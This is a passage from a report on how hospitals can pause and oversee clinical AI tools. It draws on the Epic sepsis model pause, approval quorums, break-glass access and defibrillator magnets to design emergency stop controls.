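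The share of patients who triggered alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger one. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14% with no change in anyone's score. The increase therefore does not prove that the model had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy in the 24-hospital study.

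That still leaves 410 extra alerts a day, or about 17 per hospital. Some of them may have been correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, and a model designed to detect deterioration ought to flag more such patients. If, for illustration, 12% of alerts were correct both before and after the outbreak, correct alerts would have risen from about 114 to 164 a day, and false alarms from 839 to 1,199. Nurses would have had 360 more false alarms to deal with every day, even though the model was as precise as before.

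Later evidence only partly supports the letter's explanation. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly. This kind of measure depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the pandemic had doubled everyone's score, the ranking would be unchanged, but every patient who used to score 3 would now reach the alert threshold of 6. The model may therefore have still ranked patients as well as before, while a score of 6 no longer indicated the same risk of sepsis as it had in February.

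A correct alert can also be of little use. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and that response may not suit a patient with a virus. This seems to be the best clinical argument for the pause, and it holds even if the model had not become less accurate.

### The model's record before and since

The 2021 external validation suggests that the pause probably did patients little harm, because the model had been performing poorly before the pandemic. The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with what had happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

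The validation measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had in essence trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The validation used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

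At the threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. So many unhelpful warnings are likely to cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to dismiss all warnings, including the important ones.

Only 183 of the patients whose sepsis the model caught had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert might have helped. They amount to about four patients a week over the ten and a half months of the study, out of roughly 150 flagged. If the proportions held in April 2020, the pause therefore deprived at most about four patients a week of a useful warning. The proportions may have been different, since overstretched staff could have been slower to spot sepsis without alerts. Most of these patients would probably have recovered anyway, but a delay in antibiotics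 can be fatal.

The committee could not have read any of this in published form, because the validation came out more than a year after the pause. But the underlying records already existed, and a hospital that had checked the model on its own patients in late 2019 would have known when the pandemic began how little it would lose by switching the alerts off.

Kamran and colleagues then tested whether the model gave any warning before doctors suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the model's performance three times, each time cutting off the scores at an earlier point.

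| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is no better than chance. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so a high score may largely reflect that a doctor has already started treatment. The final test is very hard because less information is available so early in a hospital stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders scored only 0.51 on it. But an early warning should tell staff something they do not know, and by that standard the alerts that Michigan paused were of little use.

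*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the model's first version. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. If the same is true within a single hospital over time, the model would be least reliable during a surge of very sick patients.

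Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one fixed formula, and customers can train it on their own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues found that the new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, with the lowest figure at Michigan, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that most of the studies in a recent meta-analysis of Epic's tools covered first-generation models. That is a fair point about the current product, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

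Hospitals still need to set their own alert thresholds when the model is trained on local data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set its threshold at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases without noticing if it was too high, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts if it was too low.

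### What should trigger a pause

Michigan's committee could not have measured the model's accuracy in time. A hospital must first know which patients had sepsis, and that often becomes clear only late in the stay or after it. In the data of Kamran and colleagues, half of the patients with sepsis were in hospital for more than 11 days. Some definitions also rely on diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign after discharge. A reliable figure for the first week of the surge might have been available only three or four weeks later, after the hospital had already acted.

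The alert rate is available immediately. For the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 9% and 10% across the 24 hospitals. By the week beginning on day 7, the share had risen to 11%, but the total number of alerts was still normal because there were fewer patients. A hospital should therefore monitor the share as well as the total, although the total is a better guide to the burden on nurses.

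Even so, an automatic monitor might not have been much faster than the nurses. Suppose a hospital had checked the share weekly and called a review when it exceeded 14%, about one and a half times the usual level. On the pooled figures, this would have triggered a review at the end of the week beginning on day 14, just when Michigan's window for the pause opens. A limit of 10.5% would have given another week's notice but produced more needless reviews, especially in a single hospital, where the numbers vary more than in a pool of 24. A daily check would be faster still, but the numbers would fluctuate even more.

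Nurses can report problems that a count of alerts doesn't show, such as alerts for patients already on treatment. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report a concern and tell them that someone has registered it. But nurses complain about alerts they receive, and they are much less likely to notice alerts that have silently stopped or patients the model misses. A hospital that waits for complaints will therefore tend to miss those failures.

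A quick review of patients' charts could fill part of the gap. If one alert in eight is normally correct, a doctor who reviews the last 50 flagged patients should find about six with sepsis. Finding none would be strong evidence of a problem, because that would happen only about once in 800 times if the alerts were working normally. Finding four would mean very little. The review would miss patients who develop sepsis later, but it would take a day or two instead of a month.

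A pause should not always require evidence of inaccuracy, though. Singh argued that even well-resourced hospitals have the capacity to respond to only a limited number of alerts. If nurses cannot act on the alerts they get, the correct ones do little good, and the false ones take time away from other patients. A hospital can measure this within days by counting the alerts each nurse gets per shift and how often anyone acts on them.

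The evidence needed to pause a model should depend on what patients would lose without it. Michigan's model had shown no clear benefit, so a sharp rise in alerts and consistent complaints from nurses were enough. The same evidence would be a weaker reason to stop COMPOSER, the San Diego model described earlier, because deaths from sepsis fell after its launch. The hospital there should first consider a milder measure, such as raising the alert threshold or suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient for some hours. In a 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, simulating an eight-hour silence after each alert substantially reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false alarms.

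### Why staff hesitate to switch alerts off

Michigan's nurses complained loudly, and the cause was obvious to everyone. More often an alert is merely useless, and the people in charge tend to leave it on. Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health gives two reasons in *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*, SeamlessMD's notes to a podcast. Nobody gets into trouble over an alert that fires too often, but when someone proposes turning one off, everyone imagines the worst that could happen. The person who asked for the alert may also have left years ago, so nobody feels entitled to approve its removal.

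Parkview reviewed its alerts and retired those that were not changing what clinicians did. Alerts that interrupt a clinician's work fell by about 25%, or more than 100,000 a month. These included decision support alerts that did not use AI, but the reluctance Ahmad describes would apply just as much to a sepsis model. That reluctance makes a hospital more likely to fail to stop a harmful tool than to stop a useful one by mistake, at least when the tool causes harm slowly.

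Ahmad would settle the matter before anyone has a stake in the tool. Each alert at Parkview should have a technical owner, who checks that it works, and a clinical or operational owner, who answers for its results. A new alert comes with measures of both success and failure. Staff check it after 30 and 60 days and retire it if it still isn't working by day 90. Ahmad also wants staff to monitor alerts consistently instead of waiting for complaints, which prompted Michigan's pause. A single committee that includes clinicians has explicit authority to retire alerts.

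These deadlines are far too long for an emergency, but a numerical limit agreed in advance would help there too. A manager who pauses a model because the alert rate has passed a written limit is following a rule, and is less open to blame than one who acts on a hunch.

Parkview's evidence that the cuts were safe is weaker. Ahmad reports that the hospital monitored safety throughout and "nothing bad happened", which he takes as a sign that the alerts had been doing nothing. He may well be right, but it is hard to identify a patient who would have benefited from a missing alert. He considers the case settled for one alert that fired 94,000 times in six months and led to action 1% of the time. That is still 940 actions, or about five a day, and whether the alert was worth keeping depends on what they were. A hospital can keep a retired alert running silently for a few months, as Michigan did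 with its sepsis scores, and check what happened to the patients who would have triggered it.

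## Requiring two people to agree: medicine checks and dual authorisation

Michigan's committee had days to decide, but a faulty AI agent can harm patients within minutes. Under the sector guide's rule on several approvers, the agent keeps running while staff look for the second person. Whether that delay is justified depends on how quickly staff can reach that person, and on whether he or she checks the decision or simply agrees. There is some evidence on both points, because cloud companies have built software for such approvals and nurses have checked each other's medicines for decades.

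### Approval in software

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, offers a tool that blocks a dangerous command until several people approve it. According to AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, the tool covers a fixed list of commands, such as opening access to a locked backup vault when an intruder may have taken over the customer's main account. Stopping a clinical AI system is not on the list, but a hospital could build a pause control that also requires several people's approval.

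AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes how a protected command is approved. When a requester tries to run the command, the software checks that they have permission to run it, then holds it as pending and emails every member of an approval team. Each approver follows a link to a portal, which shows who made the request, when, from which account and with what comment, and votes to approve or reject it.

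AWS (2026) has since added another check when approvers vote. Each approver receives a six-digit code by email and has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. Without this check, an administrator who manages staff logins could reset several approvers' passwords and cast all their votes alone.

The command runs automatically as soon as enough approvers agree. In a team of five with a threshold of three, the third approval triggers it without waiting for the other two people. AWS requires at least three people in a team and at least two approvals. The requester must still have permission when the vote succeeds, so a manager who suspects a stolen account can block the command by removing that account's permissions.

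A request expires after 24 hours, and AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* states that not responding counts as a rejection. The software records the request, the comments, and each response and its time. The team must approve any change to the team or its threshold, so an intruder cannot simply add accomplices as approvers.

AWS's approval tool would make a poor emergency stop if copied unchanged. Requests arrive by email, which few doctors read at three in the morning, and if nobody answers, the faulty system keeps running. Approvers also get no message about the outcome, so someone who voted to halt an agent would have to check whether it had stopped. AWS advises that the tool might not be the best choice for operations that need immediate execution.

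### The exception for emergencies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. One of these controls, AC-3(2), is dual authorisation, a form of multi-party authorisation in which two people must approve a command. Each organisation decides which commands need it.

NIST has changed its advice on dual authorisation in emergencies. In the explanatory text of Revision 4 of its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST states that organisations do not require dual authorisation when an immediate response is necessary for public and environmental safety. In Revision 5, NIST only asks organisations to "consider the risk" of using it in such situations. NIST also explains there that the control is meant to reduce the threat from insiders, and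 suggests rotating the duty to make collusion between the two approvers less likely.

A hospital could have relied on Revision 4 to let one technician halt a dangerous agent, if it counted a patient's safety as public safety. Under Revision 5, it has to weigh the risk itself and would be wise to record the result. Neither version forbids one person from stopping the agent. According to STIG Viewer (2013), a website that republishes US military security rules, the exception exists because getting a second approval causes delay. A separate NIST control allows staff to override access limits when a life is at risk, as long as the system records the override.

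Dual authorisation is also less standard than the sector guide's "must" might suggest. Revision 4 includes default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and AC-3(2) is in none of them. A federal agency could therefore have run even its high-impact systems on the default set without requiring a second approver.

### How many approvers

The case for a quorum rests on a short calculation. Suppose n people hold the authority to stop a system, m of them must approve, and staff can reach each one within five minutes with probability p. If the approvers' availability is independent, the chance of reaching enough of them is

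P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With p = 0.8 and a rule of two out of three, the chance that exactly two answer is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%. The chance that all three answer is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, which makes 89.6% in total.

The same formula gives the risk of a malicious stop. If p is the chance that a thief obtains each approver's credentials over some period, say 0.01, then P is the chance that the thief can halt the system. The last column of the table repeats the first calculation for a night when staff have only a 50% chance of reaching each approver.

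| Rule | Enough approvers within five minutes (p = 0.8) | Thief holds enough credentials (p = 0.01) | Enough approvers at night (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 3.0% | 87.5% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% | 50% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 0.1% | 81% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.001% | 50% |

By day, requiring two of five people to agree looks better than letting any one of three act alone, because it is very slightly more likely to produce a stop in time and about thirty times harder to abuse. If these figures are reliable, there is no reason to let one person stop the system alone.

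But the figures assume that whoever notices the fault has no authority to stop the system and must call someone who does. If the nurse or doctor at the bedside may stop it, the stop takes seconds, which is faster than any row of the table. An approver, once reached, still has to log in and understand the problem. The figures also assume that the hospital contacts all five approvers at once, as the AWS tool does. A technician who calls them one at a time will take longer.

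### Nights and shared logins

At night, a rule that requires two of three listed people to agree succeeds only half the time. Adding two more people to the list raises that to 81%, but a 40-bed hospital may not have five suitable people. Listing people who are asleep with their phones off does not improve the chance of success.

Approvers also tend to be unavailable at the same time. A cyberattack can take down a hospital's phones and logins together, and a major accident can occupy every senior doctor. Suppose staff can still reach each approver 80% of the time overall, but all of them are unreachable on one occasion in ten. Staff can then reach two of five approvers about 90% of the time instead of 99.3%, so failures become roughly fifteen times as common. Adding approvers would hardly help, because the success rate cannot exceed 90%.

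A hospital can measure how reachable its approvers are. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests that show which approvers respond, and recommends running one every 90 days. A hospital should run some of these tests at night and at weekends, because approvers who respond on a weekday morning may not respond at those times.

The security column also depends on independence. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* recounts a study of two small Swedish hospitals where staff stuck passwords above their computers, someone had written one on a consulting room wall, and the patient registration system was left logged in for everyone to use. The paper presents these habits as a way to get at patient information quickly, which is a reasonable aim for a nurse. But if two of the five approvers use the same workstation, and a thief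 who gets one login there gets both, the chance of a malicious stop under the two-of-five rule rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

Sharing a login also allows one person to act as both approvers. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* reports that most hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins and the researchers did not see it happen, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it did. The usual reasons were a lack of time or of a free computer, both likely in an emergency. A physician described how a busy colleague might answer a telephone request to approve a medicine with "Just fix it, I'm busy." An approver who responds this way to a request to halt an AI system delays the halt without adding a check.

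### What medicine checks show

Nurses' double-checks are the closest thing hospitals have to a long trial of two-person approval. Before giving certain medicines, one nurse asks another to confirm the patient, the drug and the dose. In an independent check, the second nurse works these out without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking "That's five millilitres, isn't it?"

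*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) is a study of 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded in real time how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been checked then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

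Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always complied, but the check was independent for only 36 doses (1%) and primed for 3,296 (92.5%). The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. Double-checking made no significant difference to errors. The odds ratio for an error with a double-check, compared with no double-check, was 0.89, where 1 means no difference. The margin of uncertainty ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so a useful benefit or a small harm is possible. The study shows that the policy rarely led to independent checks, but 36 are too few to show whether independent checking works.

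The result was better when double-checking was optional. Nurses asked for a double-check on 416 of the other 1,577 doses, for which policy did not require one, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. Perhaps nurses asked when they were unsure, and colleagues checked more carefully because they knew there was a doubt. Nurses may also have asked when the ward was quiet and errors were less likely anyway. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations. If the first explanation is right, a second opinion before halting an AI tool will help a doctor more when it is optional than when a second signature is required.

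The wider evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the thirteen examined whether double-checks reduced harm to patients. Adherence to double-checking policy ranged from 52% to 97% of doses.

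The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient safety organisation, accepted that good studies were lacking but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. This is a fair reply, since studies in which most checks were primed provide little evidence about independent ones. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* also provides some favourable evidence, associating double-checking with a 30% lower risk of missed doses.

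Even where checks help, the gain can be small for the effort. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a difference of about one error in every 1,160 doses. Westbrook and colleagues found that a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. Combining the two figures, which come from different hospitals, gives about 124 hours of checking for each error avoided. In the invented overnight case, the agent would submit three more wrong orders during a 6.4-minute check.

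Emergencies seem to make checks worse. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, before they reached the patient, but caught none. In 14 cases they checked the incorrect step without noticing the error. Westbrook's observers worked only between 07:00 and 22:00, so their study does not cover nights, when a second nurse is harder to find. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to double-checking, along with interruptions and heavy workloads.

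Approving a halt to an AI system differs from checking a syringe in ways that could matter. A nurse may double-check several medicines in a shift, and attention fades with repetition, whereas a manager might approve a halt once a year and take it very seriously. But the manager will have had little practice, and may be half asleep and relying entirely on what the caller says, which would strongly prime them to agree.

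Careless approval also weakens the protection against stolen logins. Under the two-of-three rule, a thief with one stolen login needs to persuade only one honest approver. If each of the other two would agree to a plausible request half the time, the chance of a malicious stop rises from 0.03% to about 2.2%. The chance is 3.0% if any one of the three can act alone, so the rule would add little security while still causing the full delay.

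### One to stop, two to restart

An asymmetric rule, under which one authorised person may stop a system but two must agree to restart it, avoids much of this.

The argument depends on comparing the harm from delaying a justified stop with the harm from pausing an agent needlessly. In the overnight case, the 20-minute wait for the second approver allowed ten more wrong orders. Suppose that only one in ten requests to stop such an agent is justified. Waiting 20 minutes every time would then allow an average of one wrong order per request. Stopping at once, and lifting each needless pause after 20 minutes, would instead mean an average of 18 minutes of unnecessary manual order entry per request. Few doctors would accept a double dose to avoid that extra work.

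By the time of a restart, the danger has stopped and there is time to think, so the AWS design fits quite well, although it is unsuitable for an emergency stop. The system stays off if an approver does not answer, and a record shows who agreed to restart it. However, the AWS portal shows approvers the requester's comments before they vote, which makes a primed check more likely. Hospitals should instead have the second person see the test results and a sample of the system's recent output, and form a view, before reading the first person's conclusion.

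A wrongful stop can also harm patients, and the asymmetric rule makes such stops easier to cause and slower to undo. If COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, saves about one life a week, mistaken pauses of 20 minutes would lead to about one death in every 500 pauses. A mistaken pause that lasts a week because the second approver is on leave would lead to one death on average. For a tool like this, the harm depends almost entirely on how long the pause lasts, so the hospital should focus on restarting it quickly. It could authorise five people instead of three to approve a restart, and set a deadline for their decision.

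It could also let a pause lapse after a set time, for example an hour, unless a second person confirms it. That would suit an alerting model with a proven benefit, since the worst result is another hour of bad alerts. It would be reckless for an agent that places orders, because the agent would start placing them again if nobody responded overnight. Devices whose sudden loss could injure a patient still need two people to stop them, unless a safe fallback takes over.

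Deliberate attacks are the better argument for a second approver. On 11 March 2026 a cyberattack hit Stryker, a medical device maker. TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* reports that the attackers said they had wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. The attack disrupted the company's orders, manufacturing and shipping, according to VPNCentral's *CISA urges companies to lock down Microsoft Intune after Stryker cyberattack*, which cites Reuters. A week later the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening After Cyberattack Against US Organization* gives device wiping as an example.

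CISA's advice applies most directly to deleting a model or disabling it permanently, because wiping a device destroys what is on it, whereas staff can lift a pause. A malicious pause is still a danger if many people have the authority to order one. If 100 nurses could each halt a system across the whole hospital, and a thief had an independent 1% chance of obtaining each login, the chance that the thief could halt the system would be 63%.

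Limiting what each person can stop reduces that danger without slowing the response to an emergency. A nurse could pause an agent on their own ward, and a few people on duty could pause it everywhere. Only an order to halt many systems at once would need two approvers. An honest user would rarely need such an order unless several tools depended on the same failing supplier. Even then, the user could act alone to pause the most dangerous tool first while the second approver logs in.

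## Access controls in an emergency: break-glass records and the defibrillator magnet

A nurse who is allowed to pause an AI agent on the ward must first prove their identity to the software, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. The sector guide requires multi-factor authentication for this and makes no exception for emergencies. Hospitals already handle two similar problems in very different ways. A clinician who needs a restricted health record in an emergency logs in, overrides the restriction and answers for it later. Staff can suspend the shocks from an implanted defibrillator without logging in, by holding a magnet over the patient's chest.

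### Overriding a record's limits

Electronic health records limit which staff may open which patients' files. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that these limits cannot be absolute because care is unpredictable and, in a crisis, clinicians' access to information matters more than privacy. The usual solution is break-glass access. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, a clinician can override the limits in a true emergency but must give a justification; the software logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards.

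Break-glass access relaxes the rules on permission in an emergency, but users still have to prove their identity. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital that has never treated them. The doctor logs in as usual, opens the file, gets a warning that it is restricted, enters a reason and reads the list of medicines. A privacy officer checks the entry the following week. For an AI pause, break-glass access would help a nurse whose role doesn't include permission to stop the system, but not one who can't log in because their hardware key is in a locker.

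US law also treats permission and identity separately. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining the electronic patient information they need in an emergency. It also requires them to verify the identity of anyone seeking that information, but it does not prescribe a method or require two-factor authentication. Both provisions concern access to patient information rather than switching software off, so a stop control that displays no patient data may fall outside the identity requirement. A hospital should still check this with its lawyers, because the Security Rule also protects the availability of patient information.

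In late 2024, the health department proposed stricter rules that would make multi-factor authentication mandatory, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. The department had planned to publish the final version in May 2026, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that it has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. The law firm suspects that only some of the proposals will survive, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most. Multi-factor authentication could well be among them.

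The HIPAA changes that the department finalised in November 2026 apply to the separate Privacy Rule. They cover matters such as patients' access to their own records, according to National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*. The existing Security Rule remains in force, so for now a hospital that requires two-factor authentication to pause an AI system is following the voluntary sector guide, not an explicit HIPAA requirement.

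### When the exception becomes routine

Break-glass access relies on clinicians using it rarely and on someone checking when they do. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

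Nobody could realistically have checked the log for misuse, because it was enormous and many of the reasons in it were uninformative or came from a preset list. Under the Norwegian access control guidance *Fact sheet 14*, organisations may let authorised staff grant themselves access, but should document the justification and follow up each case as a departure from normal procedure. If each review took five minutes, every 10,000 cases would take one reviewer more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

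Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons to work out what staff needed and how the system could provide it without an override. A hospital could use its record of AI pauses the same way. If nurses keep pausing the same tool during the evening medicine round, the tool probably needs fixing, and restricting pauses further would only hide the problem.

By contrast, emergency overrides were rare in Australia's My Health Record, a national online summary of each patient's health information. Patients can restrict their record with an access code, which clinicians may override to deal with a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. In 2019 the Australian National Audit Office reported that monthly overrides had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, but were still only about 0.1% of all access to the system.

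The override probably stayed rare because few records were locked. Providers involved in a patient's care could open the record by default, and only 0.1% of records had an access code. Staff have little reason to override rules that let them do their work. Similarly, staff who can easily silence a single bad AI alert should have less need to pause the whole tool.

Even so, only 8.2% of the emergency uses involved a record with restrictions. In the others, clinicians had used an emergency function when ordinary access would have worked. The agency running the system asked for a written explanation of every use, but some organisations did not reply. Some replies pointed to possible breaches of the law, and neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these to the privacy regulator.

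The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies. Its *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports that clinicians across the country used the override 6,557 times in 2022. According to the central log, every organisation surveyed had used it at least once. Of the 222 that answered a question about their use, 145 said they had not used it at all, and only 37 gave the right number. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Almost half of the 89 that had a written policy on recording emergency access kept no records of that access.

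These results suggest that when a pause control lets staff act first and explain later, the explanation may never come. Pauses should be easier to supervise than record access, since there will be far fewer of them. A paused tool can also display a notice to everyone who uses it, whereas snooping in a record leaves no sign on the ward. If a manager is automatically notified of each pause, nobody has to remember to check a log. The hospital should ask for the reason after the system has stopped and let the nurse answer in their own words. A compulsory menu beforehand would delay the pause and produce the kind of entries that made the Norwegian log useless.

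My Health Record has another check that does not depend on an auditor. Patients can choose to get a text message or email whenever someone uses the override, according to ANMJ's *The break glass function in My Health Record*, an article for nurses. Some will ask why it was used. Staff who rely on an AI tool can question a pause in the same way, provided the notice they receive names whoever ordered it.

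A newer proposal, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), would limit the override itself. The software would verify the patient's identity with biometrics, infer the type of emergency from physiological readings, and release only the corresponding parts of the record. A pause that covers only one ward follows the same principle. Each check before the override can fail while a patient is dying, but limiting a pause to the ward where the nurse is standing doesn't require software to infer the type of emergency.

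### A stop that needs no password

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart's rhythm. It treats a dangerously fast rhythm with a shock or a burst of rapid pacing, and paces the heart when it beats too slowly. Staff sometimes need to suspend the shocks quickly. During surgery, the current from an electric cutting instrument can resemble a fast rhythm and trigger a needless shock. Shocks can also distress a patient who is close to death.

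*Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a magnet over an ICD suspends its treatment of fast heart rhythms but not its pacing for slow ones. A magnet over a pacemaker, which only paces, normally makes it pace at a fixed rate, regardless of the heart's own signals. This is useful in surgery, because electrical interference could otherwise make the pacemaker stop pacing a patient who depends on it.

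The magnet therefore puts either device into a safe state instead of switching it off. A patient in an operating theatre can do without the implant's shocks for a while, because staff can use an external defibrillator if necessary, but a patient who depends on pacing may not survive without it. The designers of an AI stop control should likewise decide, for each function, whether patients can do without it.

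The details vary by manufacturer. The table covers conventional ICDs and combines information from the review by Özkartal and colleagues and *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators*.

| Maker | While the magnet is in place | How shock treatment resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Newer models sound a tone for 4 seconds. Staff can program the device to ignore magnets. | On removal, newer models sound a higher tone for 6 seconds, and treatment resumes when it ends. |
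| Biotronik | Treatment stays off for up to eight hours. | On removal, or automatically after eight hours |
| Boston Scientific | The device normally beeps the whole time. Staff can program it to ignore magnets. | Usually on removal, but some models have a setting that keeps treatment off afterwards. |
| Medtronic | A tone sounds for 10 to 30 seconds, unless staff have turned alerts off. | On removal |
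| Microport | The device paces with stronger pulses. | On removal, or up to 2.5 minutes later if the device had charged for a shock just before staff applied the magnet |

A continuous beep is the best of these signals, because the surgical team will know the magnet has slipped when the beeping stops. With Medtronic's tone, the magnet could slip a minute after the sound ends and nobody would know. The Boston Scientific setting that keeps treatment off after the magnet is removed has the opposite danger, because a patient could go home without protection against a cardiac arrest.

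Even a correctly placed magnet does not always work. Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025), in *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, connected 15 ICDs to a heart simulator, read out each device's settings, placed a magnet over it and simulated a cardiac arrest. The eight devices from Abbott, Boston Scientific, Medtronic and Microport immediately withheld shocks. The seven from Biotronik kept delivering shocks despite the magnet for the first five to seven minutes after the readout, and removing the magnet and putting it back made no difference. The researchers also found a shorter delay, of 1.5 minutes, in Medtronic pacemakers. As far as they knew, nobody, including the manufacturers, had reported either delay before.

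This was a laboratory test of a small number of devices, but the same failure could be dangerous in surgery. A team might check an ICD, place the magnet, wrongly assume that the shocks are off and start cutting. An AI pause could mislead staff in the same way if the hospital revokes an agent's login but an old token keeps working, because the screen would read "paused" while the agent could still act. The control should confirm the halt only once the agent can no longer place orders, and should keep showing that status throughout the pause, as the continuous beep does.

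Biotronik's eight-hour limit protects a patient if staff forget to remove the magnet. But a dying patient may start receiving shocks again overnight, so Kreimer and colleagues advise reprogramming the device within that time. Setting a time limit on an AI pause involves the same choice between guarding against a forgotten pause and risking an unwanted restart.

### Security without locking out emergency staff

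Suspending an ICD's treatment with a magnet requires no password, so any strong enough magnet can do it. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* warns that magnets in phones and their accessories can suspend treatment by accident. Someone who wanted to harm the patient could also use a magnet, but they would have to be next to the patient, and the effect normally ends when the magnet is removed.

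Changing an implant's settings by radio is riskier than using a magnet, because the person sending the command may be farther away and the change can last. This is the main argument for requiring strong authentication for wireless commands. The argument against it is that a patient may collapse far from home and be taken to a hospital that has no key to the implant, where a doctor who cannot get past the security may be unable to treat them. Security researchers have looked for compromises that give people near the patient more control than people far away, such as a key that the patient carries, a radio link that works only at very short range, or a worn device that blocks commands until someone removes it.

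A key that the patient carries may be missing, or useless if the patient has to enter a code. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* proposes a card that gives access to medical records and requires a personal identification number (PIN), so that a thief cannot simply read it. Fuller access also requires the patient's approval. Because an unconscious patient cannot give approval, the design includes a break-glass option.

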